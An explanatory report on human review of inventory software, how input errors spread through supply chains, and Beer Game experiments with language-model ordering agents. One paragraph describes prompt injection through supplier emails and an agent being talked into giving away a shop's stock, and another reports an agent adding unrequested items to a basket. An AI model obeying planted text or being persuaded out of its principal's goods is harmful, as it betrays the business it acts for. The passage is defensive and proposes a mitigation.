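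Forecast accuracy doesn't translate directly into profit, so field experiments are better evidence of what overrides are worth. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment with an American car parts retailer whose software flagged poorly selling products for removal from its shops. The buyers overrode more than half of these choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

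Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage. New products have little sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts also go mostly through dealers, so the retailer has little data of its own on demand for them. The buyers could ask the manufacturers how a part was selling. They did worse than the software on mature and declining products, which made up most of the retailer's range.

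A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could change the forecasts that went into the inventory software than when the software ran alone. This may be because the merchants changed an input and let the software calculate the rest, while the buyers in the first experiment overruled its final choice. The two experiments involved different decisions, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

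The researchers also set out when a change improves a forecast. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the amount the merchant adds or subtracts. Ignoring any average bias, the error after the change has this variance:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

The merchant's changes add variance of their own, var(η). They reduce the total variance of the errors only if they offset the software's errors enough, which requires a covariance between the two below −½ × var(η). A merchant who knows something useful can therefore still make forecasts worse by also making many changes that have little basis. At this chain, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, well below the threshold of about −1,180, so the variance of the errors fell by about 1,768.

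The benefit of the merchants' changes varied widely across products. The *Web Appendix* to the study covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For growth products, the changes cut the mean squared error, the average of the squared forecast errors, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. When the researchers sorted all the products into ten groups by gross margin, the two highest-margin groups accounted for 97% of the total gain in profit. In three of the lower-margin groups, the changes reduced profit.

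Among established products, the merchants changed higher-margin and lower-margin ones at nearly the same rate, about 82% and 79%. A company could probably have removed four-fifths of the products from routine review and kept nearly all the benefit.

These results support doing much less routine review of established, low-value products while continuing to review new products and the few that earn most of the money. At the supermarket chain, a planner would leave ordinary sauce orders alone but check the first orders for a new pasta range. A rule that flags only unusual quantities would miss many of those first orders, because a new product has no past orders to compare them with.

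### Too little trust and too much

The buyers in the car parts experiment trusted the software too little, and food shops have a similar problem. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of product and shop in one supermarket chain and found that store managers consistently changed the automatic order proposals. Managers may change them because the company judges them on something other than the costs the software minimises, or because they think the software is wrong. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports that ReFED, an American organisation that studies food waste, found that store staff frequently overrode accurate AI recommendations for fresh produce.

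People don't always ignore good advice. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced order recommendations in only some of its shops. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent less time on ordering each day.

Reviewers can also trust software too much, especially when they are busy. *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that gave participants an algorithm's advice and varied how much work was waiting. Participants were more willing to use the advice when the workload was high. Those with a good algorithm made better recommendations than people with no algorithm, but those with a poor one did slightly worse.

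Relying on advice under pressure is sensible if the advice is good, but the ten planners with 72 seconds a case have little chance to find out whether it is. A port strike would make this worse. It would produce more flagged cases, making planners more inclined to accept the agent's proposals, and on the same day it would put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where those proposals would be less reliable.

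People who take an algorithm's advice don't necessarily decide faster. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that the roughly 400 participants in an experiment were reluctant to use the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. A company that assumes a recommendation will cut review time from three minutes to one may find that its planners still take two.

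The classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* gives a more encouraging picture of human review. Participants managed one product at a time and could read the agent's reasoning before each order. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the ordering formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The language model sometimes missed this and followed the formula. Participants often noticed and ordered more.

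Average scores could improve simply because weak players copy the agent and strong players ignore it. The researchers tested for this by comparing the distributions of scores. Suppose 80% of players beat a certain score with the agent's advice, but only 20% would have beaten it with the better of their own unaided score and the agent's. Then at least 60% of players must have done better with the advice than either they or the agent would have done alone. In the three games, this minimum share was about 60%, 30% and 36%.

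These are good results because, according to the study, teams of people and AI often fail to beat the better of the two working alone. The experiment shows that a reviewer can catch a lost order, but its participants had only one product to think about. A planner with 400 cases to clear in a day works under very different conditions.

### From approving orders to setting goals

Vendors are responding to the shortage of reviewers by having planners approve fewer actions and spend more time setting goals and limits. Blue Yonder's *User Experience Strategy* sums this up as "Agents execute. People direct." In *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026), the company's chief executive, Duncan Angove, describes operators who spend their time "expressing intent, guardrails, objectives" instead of clicking through tasks. Blue Yonder is also removing steps that it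 thinks no longer need a person's confirmation. Chris Burchett told SiliconANGLE that Blue Yonder's agents have already moved from monitoring to "more autonomous actions" (*Supply chain operations turns agentic*, 2026).

o9's chief executive, Chakri Gottemukkala, uses the term "span of control" for the range of decisions that one person can influence. According to o9 Solutions, some companies have more than 1,000 planners, and their executives are asking whether automation could reduce that number dramatically. The remaining planners would concentrate on strategy. Gottemukkala also questions whether the existing work is worth doing, asking whether people add value or destroy it each time they touch a plan. The override studies show that this is a fair question.

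Blue Yonder's *UX Evolution* gives the example of a transport planner who starts the day with a recommendation to reroute freight between Chicago and Atlanta. The planner sees that one of the proposed carriers has recently missed several pickups and, instead of rejecting the plan, tightens the reliability threshold for that route. The software drops the carrier, and the planner approves the revised plan. If the new threshold stays in place, it will also improve later plans.

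Mistakes in goals and limits spread just as widely. Raising the service target for sauce from 95% to 99.9% nearly doubles its safety stock, and if the same setting covers 20,000 products, safety stock increases for all of them. A company that stops reviewing individual orders therefore has good reason to review changes to targets and limits more carefully than before, perhaps by requiring a second person's approval.

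*Autonomy Is a UX Shift*, an essay by Blue Yonder's designers, calls autonomy "a redistribution of authority inside the enterprise". In its main example, software moves stock to protect service in one region and raises costs in another, although nobody has approved that trade-off. Service and finance managers used to argue about such choices in meetings, which were slow, but everyone knew who had made the decision.

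According to the essay, leaders trust autonomous software only when its priorities are explicit, its authority has clear limits, people can understand its trade-offs, and intervening steadies the system. Otherwise, new decisions build on earlier ones before anyone has reviewed them. The second essay in the series adds that the company should decide in advance who gets an alert, at what threshold and with what authority. Where it hasn't, employees override the software more often and bring back unofficial approvals. A company could therefore pay for autonomous software and still have people checking its work, with no record of what they checked.

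The classroom experiment also tested a version close to directing an agent, in which the agent placed every order and participants could give it written guidance every four periods. The table compares average scores on the same three games.

| Who made the decisions | Average score |
|---|---|
| The ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, after seeing the formula's proposal | 0.466 |
| The agent alone | 0.482 |
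| The agent, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person, after reading the agent's advice | 0.534 |

Guiding the agent did no better than leaving it alone, and having people approve or change each order gave the best result. This is evidence against the vendors' argument, but it isn't decisive. The participants wrote free-form advice that the agent had to interpret, whereas a planning platform can enforce a numerical limit. The researchers also expect that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap. And a company with 200,000 order lines a day can't have people approve or change every one.

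Planners who are responsible for more lines have no more time to review them. With ten planners, each is responsible for 20,000 lines a day but can review only 160 at three minutes each, and the software decides which 160. On its product page, Blue Yonder promises a daily AI briefing on what happened, why it matters and "what needs your attention". This is convenient, but a planner who relies on it sees only the problems that the system has recognised.

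*UX Evolution* acknowledges that systems "frame options before users intervene", even when all the user sees is a request for approval. The Chicago planner noticed that the carrier was unreliable because the plan appeared on the screen. If the company had let the agent carry out any reroute with a modest extra cost, the plan would have gone ahead without anyone checking the carrier's record.

The worst errors are those that also keep the agent from flagging them. If an agent overlooks the email about glass jars, it orders too little sauce, and nothing in the information it used would cause it to flag the order. A better-designed screen won't help the planner find this error, so someone has to review orders the software hasn't flagged.

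A random sample is one way to do that. Checking 200 unflagged lines a day would take planners about ten hours of work. In the invented example with a 2% flagging rate, 400 of the 196,000 unflagged lines are wrong, so the sample would find about 12 of them in 30 days. That is enough to estimate roughly how many errors go unflagged and to notice if the number rises sharply.

Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single very expensive mistake. To catch one, the chain needs a check that doesn't share the agent's information, such as a separate program that compares suppliers' confirmed delivery dates with the lead times in the database. If the sauce supplier had confirmed a date ten days late and the database still listed a lead time of seven days, the program would alert a planner even though the agent had flagged nothing.

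## How a wrong input or decision spreads through a supply chain

A supplier that receives an order for sauce usually can't tell whether the order reflects real sales or a mistake in the customer's database, so it buys tomatoes and jars either way. A wrong number can therefore lead several companies to buy or make goods before anyone checks it, and they still have those goods after someone corrects the number.

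### Where errors start

The most common faulty input is probably the stock record. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 11 British supermarkets with physical counts and found that about 65% of products had a wrong figure. The median error was four units (30%) where the record was too low and three units (33%) where it was too high. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) also found errors in 65% of nearly 370,000 records at another retailer, though other studies have put the share as low as 20%.

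The software buys stock the shop already has when the stock record is too low, and orders late or sometimes never when it is too high. Suppose the record shows ten jars of sauce but the shelf is empty. No jars sell, so the record stays at ten and the software doesn't reorder. Using a matched pair of shops, Rekik and colleagues estimate that counting the stock raised a shop's sales by about 11% over the next two months, entirely through products whose records had been too high. The team that prepared each count also tidied the shop and returned misplaced items, which may explain part of the increase.

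An agent could correct a record when sales stop unexpectedly, but the correction can also be wrong. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility that attributed about 80% of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting them.

Lead times are often just as unreliable. In *P2P*, an SAP blog post that also promotes the company's analysis software, Breitrueck (2022) reports that the planned delivery time in customers' systems never equals the actual one. In one example, some employees counted a week as five days and others as seven, so they entered a supplier's "six weeks" as either 30 days or 42. When they entered 30, the software ordered 12 days too late.

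An agent that reads suppliers' messages can introduce new errors. It might mistake a ten-day delay for a ten-day lead time, or apply an email about glass jars to everything the supplier sells, which would inflate orders for tinned tomatoes.

Some mistakes have no apparent source. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes a shopping agent that put 72 eggs in an investor's basket, although eggs weren't on the list. The agent found no note explaining why. The investor had checked out without noticing the eggs, so human approval didn't catch the error.

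Someone can also plant text to mislead an agent. A language model receives its instructions and the emails it processes as the same kind of input, so a message worded as an instruction may change what the agent does. Ordinary persuasion sometimes works too. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an agent that ran a small shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A company can reduce the risk by letting an agent take only a date and a quantity from a supplier's message and checking both against the open order before changing anything.

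Even when every input is right, the goal can leave out a cost. Suppose the chain tells an agent to minimise the price per case but leaves out storage costs. When the supplier offers a discount on 2,000 cases, the agent buys them, although the chain needs only 293. The supplier then receives no further orders for about 17 days.

### A lead time of 70 days, and one of 8.4

The order-up-to rule shows how much damage one wrong number can do. In the table, only the sauce's lead time in the database changes. The true lead time is seven days and the inventory position is 600 cases.

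| Lead time entered | Target stock | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 681 cases | 81 cases |
| 7 days (correct) | 893 cases | 293 cases |
| 8.4 days (20% too long) | 1,041 cases | 441 cases |
| 70 days (an extra zero) | 7,378 cases | 6,778 cases |

The extra zero causes the largest error but is also the easiest to stop. A cap of either 500 cases or three times the usual order would hold the 6,778-case order. If the order went out, the chain would have 6,485 cases too many and would buy no more sauce for about 65 days.

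The 20% error passes both caps and raises the order once, by 148 cases. After that, the chain again orders only what the shops take. Nothing looks unusual from the second day on, but the chain carries about a day and a half of extra stock until someone corrects the lead time.

This hardly matters for one product, but a manager or an agent might add 20% to every lead time after a bad month of deliveries. If that affected 5,000 products that sell like the sauce, the chain would buy 740,000 extra cases in one night. A limit on the night's total purchases would be much more likely to catch this than a limit on each order.

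The five-day error makes the order smaller, so the order also passes both caps. The target is 681 cases, but the shops take 800 on average in the eight days the target has to cover, so the warehouse would regularly run out.

Garro and colleagues describe a medical technology company whose production plans came out too high even when its demand figures were accurate. The causes included wrong lead times and capacity limits, an incomplete view of the stock in the company's network, and errors in netting, the step that subtracts existing stock from what the company needs. If netting missed the 200 cases of sauce already on order, for example, the software would buy them again, and the order for 493 cases would still fall within a cap of 500.

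Its demand signal was cut by about $100 million within months, with no loss of service. That amount is a planning figure, not money saved, and Garro and colleagues don't separate the effect of the corrected settings from that of better netting, forecast checks and other process changes. Without the planners' overrides, more of the excess would probably have become actual production.

### From orders to transfers and trucks

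An error in one warehouse's settings can cause a shortage in another. Suppose only the northern warehouse has the wrong lead time, 8.4 days, so it appears to be 148 cases short. The southern warehouse has 150 cases set aside for a promotion next week, and an agent sends 148 of them north. When the promotion starts, the southern warehouse runs short and places an urgent order. A planner who reviews that order will find a correct lead time, an accurate stock count and a real shortage, because the mistake is in the northern warehouse's settings.

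The extra 740,000 cases also need about 470 trucks, at 60 cases to a pallet and 26 pallets to a truck. Once its usual carriers have no trucks left, the chain may have to pay more for trucks on the open market. Unneeded sauce can then take up the cheaper trucks while urgent goods travel at the higher price.

Correcting a wrong lead time doesn't cancel the purchase orders, transfers and truck bookings that were based on it. Companies in the chain have to find each one and cancel it separately, if they still can. Finding them is much easier if the agent logs the lead time it used for each decision as well as the decision itself.

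### How suppliers amplify the error

Orders usually vary more than sales, and the swings grow as orders pass from shops back to factories. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect after noticing that orders for nappies fluctuated much more than babies' need for them. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) first describe an imaginary shop where the effect doesn't occur. The shop never revises its forecast, its supplier always has stock and delivers after a fixed time, placing an order has no fixed cost, and prices stay the same. Under the order-up-to rule, this shop orders what it sold in the previous period.

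Each of the four causes arises when one of these conditions changes. A shop that raises its forecast after a busy week orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra for the higher demand it now expects. A shop that expects its supplier to ration scarce goods asks for more than it needs. Fixed ordering costs lead shops to place larger, less frequent orders, and discounts lead them to stock up and then stop buying. All four responses are sensible for the individual shop, so an agent can make good decisions for one company and still destabilise its suppliers. Lee and colleagues cite trade estimates of 12.5% to 25% in excess costs from unneeded materials, spare capacity, overtime, storage and premium freight.

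Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how much variance forecasting and lead times add. For a company that forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods, they found that:

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here L is the lead time plus one review period, as Simchi-Levi, who co-wrote the paper, explains in the MIT lecture slides *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. This L therefore corresponds to L + r in the order-up-to formula.

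Suppose L is 4 days and p is 10, and one day's sales are ten cases above normal. The ten-day average rises by one case, so the target, which covers four days, rises by four. The company orders 14 extra cases, ten to replace what it sold and four to reach the higher target. Ten days later, the busy day drops out of the average and the order is four cases below normal. Each day's deviation therefore affects orders twice, first multiplied by 1.4 and later by −0.4. If daily sales are independent, the variance of orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of sales, which matches the formula.

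When each company sees only the orders of the company it supplies, each stage of the supply chain multiplies the variance of orders. The variance still grows, but more slowly, when every company receives the shops' sales data and uses the same forecast.

| Stage | Order variance ÷ shop demand variance, without shared data | With shared sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.88 |
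| 3 | 9.53 | 6.28 |

Because variance is measured in squared units, a ratio of 9.53 means that the typical swing is about three times as large.

These figures assume that every company uses the order-up-to rule with a moving average, that demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, and that companies can return surplus stock for free. The result is exact if the companies hold no safety stock based on variability (z = 0), and is otherwise a minimum. Free returns are unrealistic, but *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, reports simulations in which this assumption made little difference. If high sales on one day tend to follow high sales the day before, the minimum is lower. However, *Operations & Supply Chain Management* states that the order-up-to rule with a moving average always causes some amplification, whatever the demand pattern or lead time.

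A larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean proportionally higher costs. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) cites research showing that the ratio can be useless for judging costs unless it is linked to details such as lead times and how often a company makes decisions.

A false order spreads the same way as a real change in demand. Suppose the sauce maker and the jar factory both order with an L of 4 and a ten-day average. The chain's 148 extra cases lead the sauce maker to order jars for 207 extra cases and the jar factory to order glass for 290. When the chain corrects its lead time and cuts its orders by 148, each supplier cuts back more than its customer did. By then the jar factory may have paid for overtime to make jars the sauce maker no longer needs.

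Shared sales data would help in a way the formula doesn't capture. If the sauce maker could see that the shops were still selling 100 cases a day, it could question the larger order before buying any jars.

Companies can also reduce the swings by reacting less to each day's sales. For the supermarket's sauce, where L is 8, the formula gives a ratio of 3.88 with a ten-day average and 1.68 with a 30-day average. But the longer average takes longer to reflect a real change in demand. Another method is to order only part of the difference between the target and the inventory position. *Deepbullwhip* describes this as lowering the peak amplification but slowing the recovery of stock.

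Updating lead times automatically can make the swings worse. SAP's *Detect and manage changes in supplier lead time* advertises software that extracts lead times from past orders and updates them automatically, although a planner approves the changes that Lead Time Intelligence proposes. This should correct many outdated figures. But Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017), in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*, found that re-estimating lead times is itself a major cause of the bullwhip effect. Even if the demand forecast never changes, the ratio is:

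1 + 2 × μ² × s² ÷ (m² × σ²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand, s is the standard deviation of the lead time, and m is the number of past lead times in the average. If the lead time for sauce has a standard deviation of one day, averaging the last five lead times gives a ratio of 3. Averaging the last 20 reduces it to about 1.13, but a real slowdown at the supplier then takes longer to show up in the average.

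Michna and colleagues assume that a company's orders don't affect its supplier's delivery times, but they also describe other research that treats the supplier as a queue, where more variable orders lead to longer waits. If planning software updates lead times automatically, this effect could create a loop. An overestimated lead time inflates orders, which overload the supplier and slow deliveries, and the software then records a longer lead time. Someone who checked the original estimate against recent deliveries might conclude that it had been right.

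### When speed helps and when it makes an error worse

Gieger and Metzger write that the whole cycle of detecting a problem, deciding, acting and learning can now take minutes instead of days. They also warn that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale.

The benefit of letting an agent act without approval is clearest in a real shortage. When the glass shortage begins, the warehouse has enough sauce for four days, and a transfer takes two. If an agent books the transfer immediately, the shops stay supplied. If the request waits four days for approval, the shops go without sauce for two days and lose about 200 cases of sales.

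Quick decisions can also reduce the bullwhip effect, because each day spent waiting for approval adds a day to the lead time. Cutting L from 4 days to 3 lowers the ratio at each stage from 2.12 to 1.78. Over three stages without shared data, the cumulative ratio falls from about 9.5 to 5.6.

How often the software runs has little effect on an error that raises stock only once. With a lead time of 8.4 days, the chain buys the extra 148 cases whether the rule runs daily or hourly. Errors that repeat are much more dangerous. If a broken connection kept new purchase orders from appearing in the stock-on-order figure, software that runs once a night would order 293 cases and not repeat the mistake until the next night. An agent that runs every hour would place 24 of these orders in a day, for 7,032 cases, and a cap of 500 cases per order would not stop any of them.

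One precaution is to stop an agent from reordering a product until its previous order appears in the data it reads. This wouldn't prevent every kind of build-up. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that small differences between repeated runs of the same agents can also grow over time (*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, 2026).

The money committed to a repeated error can be estimated with a simple product:

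money committed = cost per wrong decision × wrong decisions per day × days until someone notices

Faster agents increase the second number, but a company needs better monitoring to reduce the third. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an automated coding project at Amazon ran up a bill of $1.8 million over nearly five months before anyone noticed. That is about $12,000 a day, which is easy to overlook in a company of Amazon's size. The project was unrelated to supply chains, but a large retailer could miss a small daily surplus in its purchases in the same way. Physical evidence of the error also takes time to appear, since the first unneeded sauce arrives after seven days, and an hourly agent has run 168 times by then.

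Whether an agent should act immediately depends on what waiting costs compared with what a mistake costs. Suppose a delay costs W when the decision is right, a wrong decision costs C, and a reviewer would catch a share c of the wrong ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, acting immediately is cheaper on average if the agent's error rate is below:

W ÷ (W + c × C)

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, delaying the sauce transfer costs $2,000 in lost profit, and a wrong transfer costs $3,000. Review is then worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than about 45% of the time. Holding an order for fresh milk until morning might lose only $50, while a badly oversized order could cost $20,000, so the limit falls to about 0.3%, or one mistake in roughly 320 orders. These costs are invented, but they show why one rule for all of an agent's actions would be too strict for some and too loose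 for others.

This calculation treats each mistake as a separate event. If someone adds 20% to 5,000 lead times, the agent makes 5,000 wrong decisions in one night, and a low error rate in the preceding weeks would not have predicted them.

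## Experiments with language models placing the orders

Unlike the order-up-to rule, a language model may place different orders for the same inputs, and each company's order becomes its supplier's demand. Researchers have tested the effects by letting language models place the orders in a classroom game, in simulated inventories and in a few real shops.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a simulation from the 1960s that business schools use to teach how supply chains behave. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another.

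In the version Long and colleagues used, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. The players try to minimize the total cost of all four companies.

One small change in demand can lead to over-ordering. Suppose a retailer has no spare stock when sales double from 4 to 8 cases a week. Only 4 cases arrive in each of the next three weeks, so the retailer falls 4, then 8, then 12 cases behind. A player who forgets about beer already on order adds the whole backlog to each new order and asks for 12, 16 and 20 cases. Those orders include 24 extra cases to clear a backlog of 12, so the other 12 become surplus stock. The wholesaler has seen orders jump from 4 to 20 cases and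 may start making the same mistake.

### Low average costs, but large differences between runs

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to an agent. Every week, each agent received figures for its stock, backlog, last order and last delivery, along with its customer's latest order, and replied with the quantity to order. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, using the same customer demand and instructions every time.

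| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

With the same setup, a company that tried GPT-5 mini once could therefore have seen a cost close to the average or more than twice the average.

The researchers compared the AI results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in 12 groups. Most of the student results come from a 20-week version, in which the students' average cost was 3,207. The best AI setup averaged 652, or 80% less. According to the study's text, it combined Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, with a spending limit and shared data on customer demand. But an appendix table labels the model Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it is unclear which of the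 two produced the result.

The students' average cost is high because a few groups did very badly. The median group had a cost of 1,735, and the best AI setup's average was 62% lower. The best group's cost was 695.5, only slightly above that AI average. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged 2,142, which was lower than the student average but higher than the median group's cost.

The students' costs also varied more than the agents', with a standard deviation of about 93% of the average even after the researchers excluded one group with a cost of 208,920. This figure measures differences between groups, not how much one group's costs would vary if it played again, but it suggests that the agents were unreliable more by the standards of software than by those of people.

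Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students, so comparing the agents with students isn't obviously unfair. The comparison is less useful to a company that already has planning software, because the agents' 80% saving over students might be much smaller, or disappear, against a well-tuned ordering rule.

### Agent bullwhip

Orders generally varied more between runs at stages further up the supply chain. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders with Qwen-3 4B were nearly the same in all 30 runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences at each stage also tended to grow as the weeks passed.

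Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip". For one stage and one week, they measure it as:

variance of the stage's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across runs

A ratio above 1 means the differences between runs grow up the chain. Suppose that in three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 1 and 16, so the ratio is 16. The same calculation can show whether the differences grow over time by comparing one stage's orders in successive weeks.

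The classical bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one run. If a chain had large swings that were identical in every run, it would have a classical bullwhip but no agent bullwhip, and a planner could at least prepare for the swings.

To check that the differences came from the agents, the researchers also ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. Orders still diverged between runs, again most at the upper stages. The researchers call this part of the problem "decision bullwhip", since demand can't have caused it.

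They also explain it with a simplified model in which every stage uses an order-up-to target but adds a random error to it each week. An error affects orders twice. If an agent sets its target five cases too high this week, it orders five extra cases, and when it returns to the right target next week, it orders five fewer. The next stage then treats both changes as news about demand. If all stages make errors of the same typical size, the variance of orders at stage k, with demand held fixed, is at least:

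2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

σ is the standard deviation of the error, θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand in the target, and λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. With a target of four weeks' demand and a weight of 0.1, Γ is about 1.97. If each agent's error has a standard deviation of five cases, the retailer's orders vary between runs by at least 7 cases and the factory's by at least 27.

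Reacting less to each new order brings Γ closer to 1, which greatly reduces the classical bullwhip effect. But every stage still adds its own errors, so some agent bullwhip remains. The formula assumes errors are independent and a company can place a negative order, so it describes the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect in a real supply chain.

### Why voting didn't help

A common way to get steadier answers from a language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for each order. The orders still varied substantially between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

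The researchers attribute these results to the models' lack of a sound ordering policy. In their view, the models overreact to backlogs and neglect goods on the way, so a hundred samples can repeat the same mistake. This explains the high costs better than the variation, since a model that made the same mistake every time would produce consistent results.

Close votes may explain the rest. Suppose the model orders 8 cases with a probability of 55% and 20 cases with a probability of 45%. 20 cases will still win a vote over 100 samples about 15% of the time. Four agents make 100 decisions in a 25-week game, and a single different result can give two runs different stock levels, so that the agents in each run base their later orders on different information.

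### Spending limits and shared demand data

Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand worked much better than voting. The cap limited how much an agent could order when it overreacted to a shortage, which reduced the jump in orders to its supplier.

The table shows average costs in the 20-week game, including the effect of telling every agent what customers had bought that week.

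| Model | No changes | Shared demand | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The choice of model mattered most. When Qwen-3 4B placed the orders without any help, costs were already 77% below the students' average, and the other measures only increased the reduction to 80%. For GPT-5 mini, sharing demand data added almost nothing once the spending limit was in place.

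The limit changed the best model's average cost only slightly but did more to prevent bad runs. In the 25-week game, it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%.

The researchers knew in advance that customers would buy 184 cases over those 25 weeks, so they could set a sensible limit, but a supermarket chain has to base its limit on a forecast. If demand for sauce tripled, a limit of twice the expected demand would block orders the chain needed, and a much higher limit would do little to stop panic buying.

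More information didn't always help. When the agents also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than when they received only the current week's demand. Data on stock and on goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This is surprising because neglecting goods in transit is the classic mistake in the game.

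The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Asking the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and storage costs, instead of total costs, reduced GPT-4o mini's cost by 44%. The same change raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, according to the paper's appendix, although Long and colleagues call the effect on advanced models negligible. Some of these increases may be due to chance, but a company that edits its agent's instructions would be wise to repeat its tests afterwards.

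### Retraining the model

The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games. They compared each decision with the same role's decisions in the same week of the other games, and adjusted the model to make decisions that were followed by lower costs more likely. Demand in the training games varied randomly around a steady level, so the model didn't practise on the increase from four cases to eight that it faced in the test.

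| Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Retraining | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The retrained model's worst run cost less than the 1,582.5 recorded by the best student group that played for 25 weeks. Its orders also stayed below 100 cases without a spending limit, though that is still a loose ceiling when customers in the game never buy more than eight cases a week. The spending limit made runs about as consistent as retraining did, relative to their average cost, but that average was about 30% higher.

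Training succeeded when one model learned from the experience of all four roles and four copies of it then played separately. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

The most effective reward in the successful version was also each agent's own later cost, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from pooling the experience of all four roles, and less from telling each agent what the whole chain had spent. A company that owns its factory, warehouses and shops could pool its records this way. An independent sauce maker, its jar supplier and a supermarket chain would have to give their costs to a common developer, and they have good commercial reasons not to. Companies also can't retrain a model this way unless its developer gives them access, but they can limit how much any model spends.

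### Other simulated tests

Later versions of the Beer Game change who the players are. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), the language model plays only the retailer, and fixed equations place the orders for the other three stages. Demand rises from 100 units to 400. Using a single agent makes its decisions easier to judge, but the test can't show how the errors of four agents combine. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) studies human behaviour by giving the roles to models that imitate people who differ in how deeply they think about the rest of the chain.

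Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested how well language models imitate people rather than how well they order. They gave the models the instructions from nine published experiments on how people make operational decisions. The models usually reproduced the average effects but not the range of human responses. A company could use simulated planners to guess how people would react to a new rule on average, but it couldn't rely on them to show how often someone would place an extreme order, which matters most to a supplier.

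Zhang and colleagues also found that the models showed the same bias as people about how stock is financed. In the original experiment, people ordered more stock when they financed it themselves than when customers paid in advance. A language model that chooses order quantities might therefore respond to how a payment scheme looks as well as what it costs. These tests used older models that lacked the reasoning functions of newer ones.

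In one of the nine experiments, on the bullwhip effect, people's orders swung less when they could see stock levels along the chain. The agents in Long and colleagues' game often did worse with similar information, so a remedy that helps human planners needs a separate test with agents.

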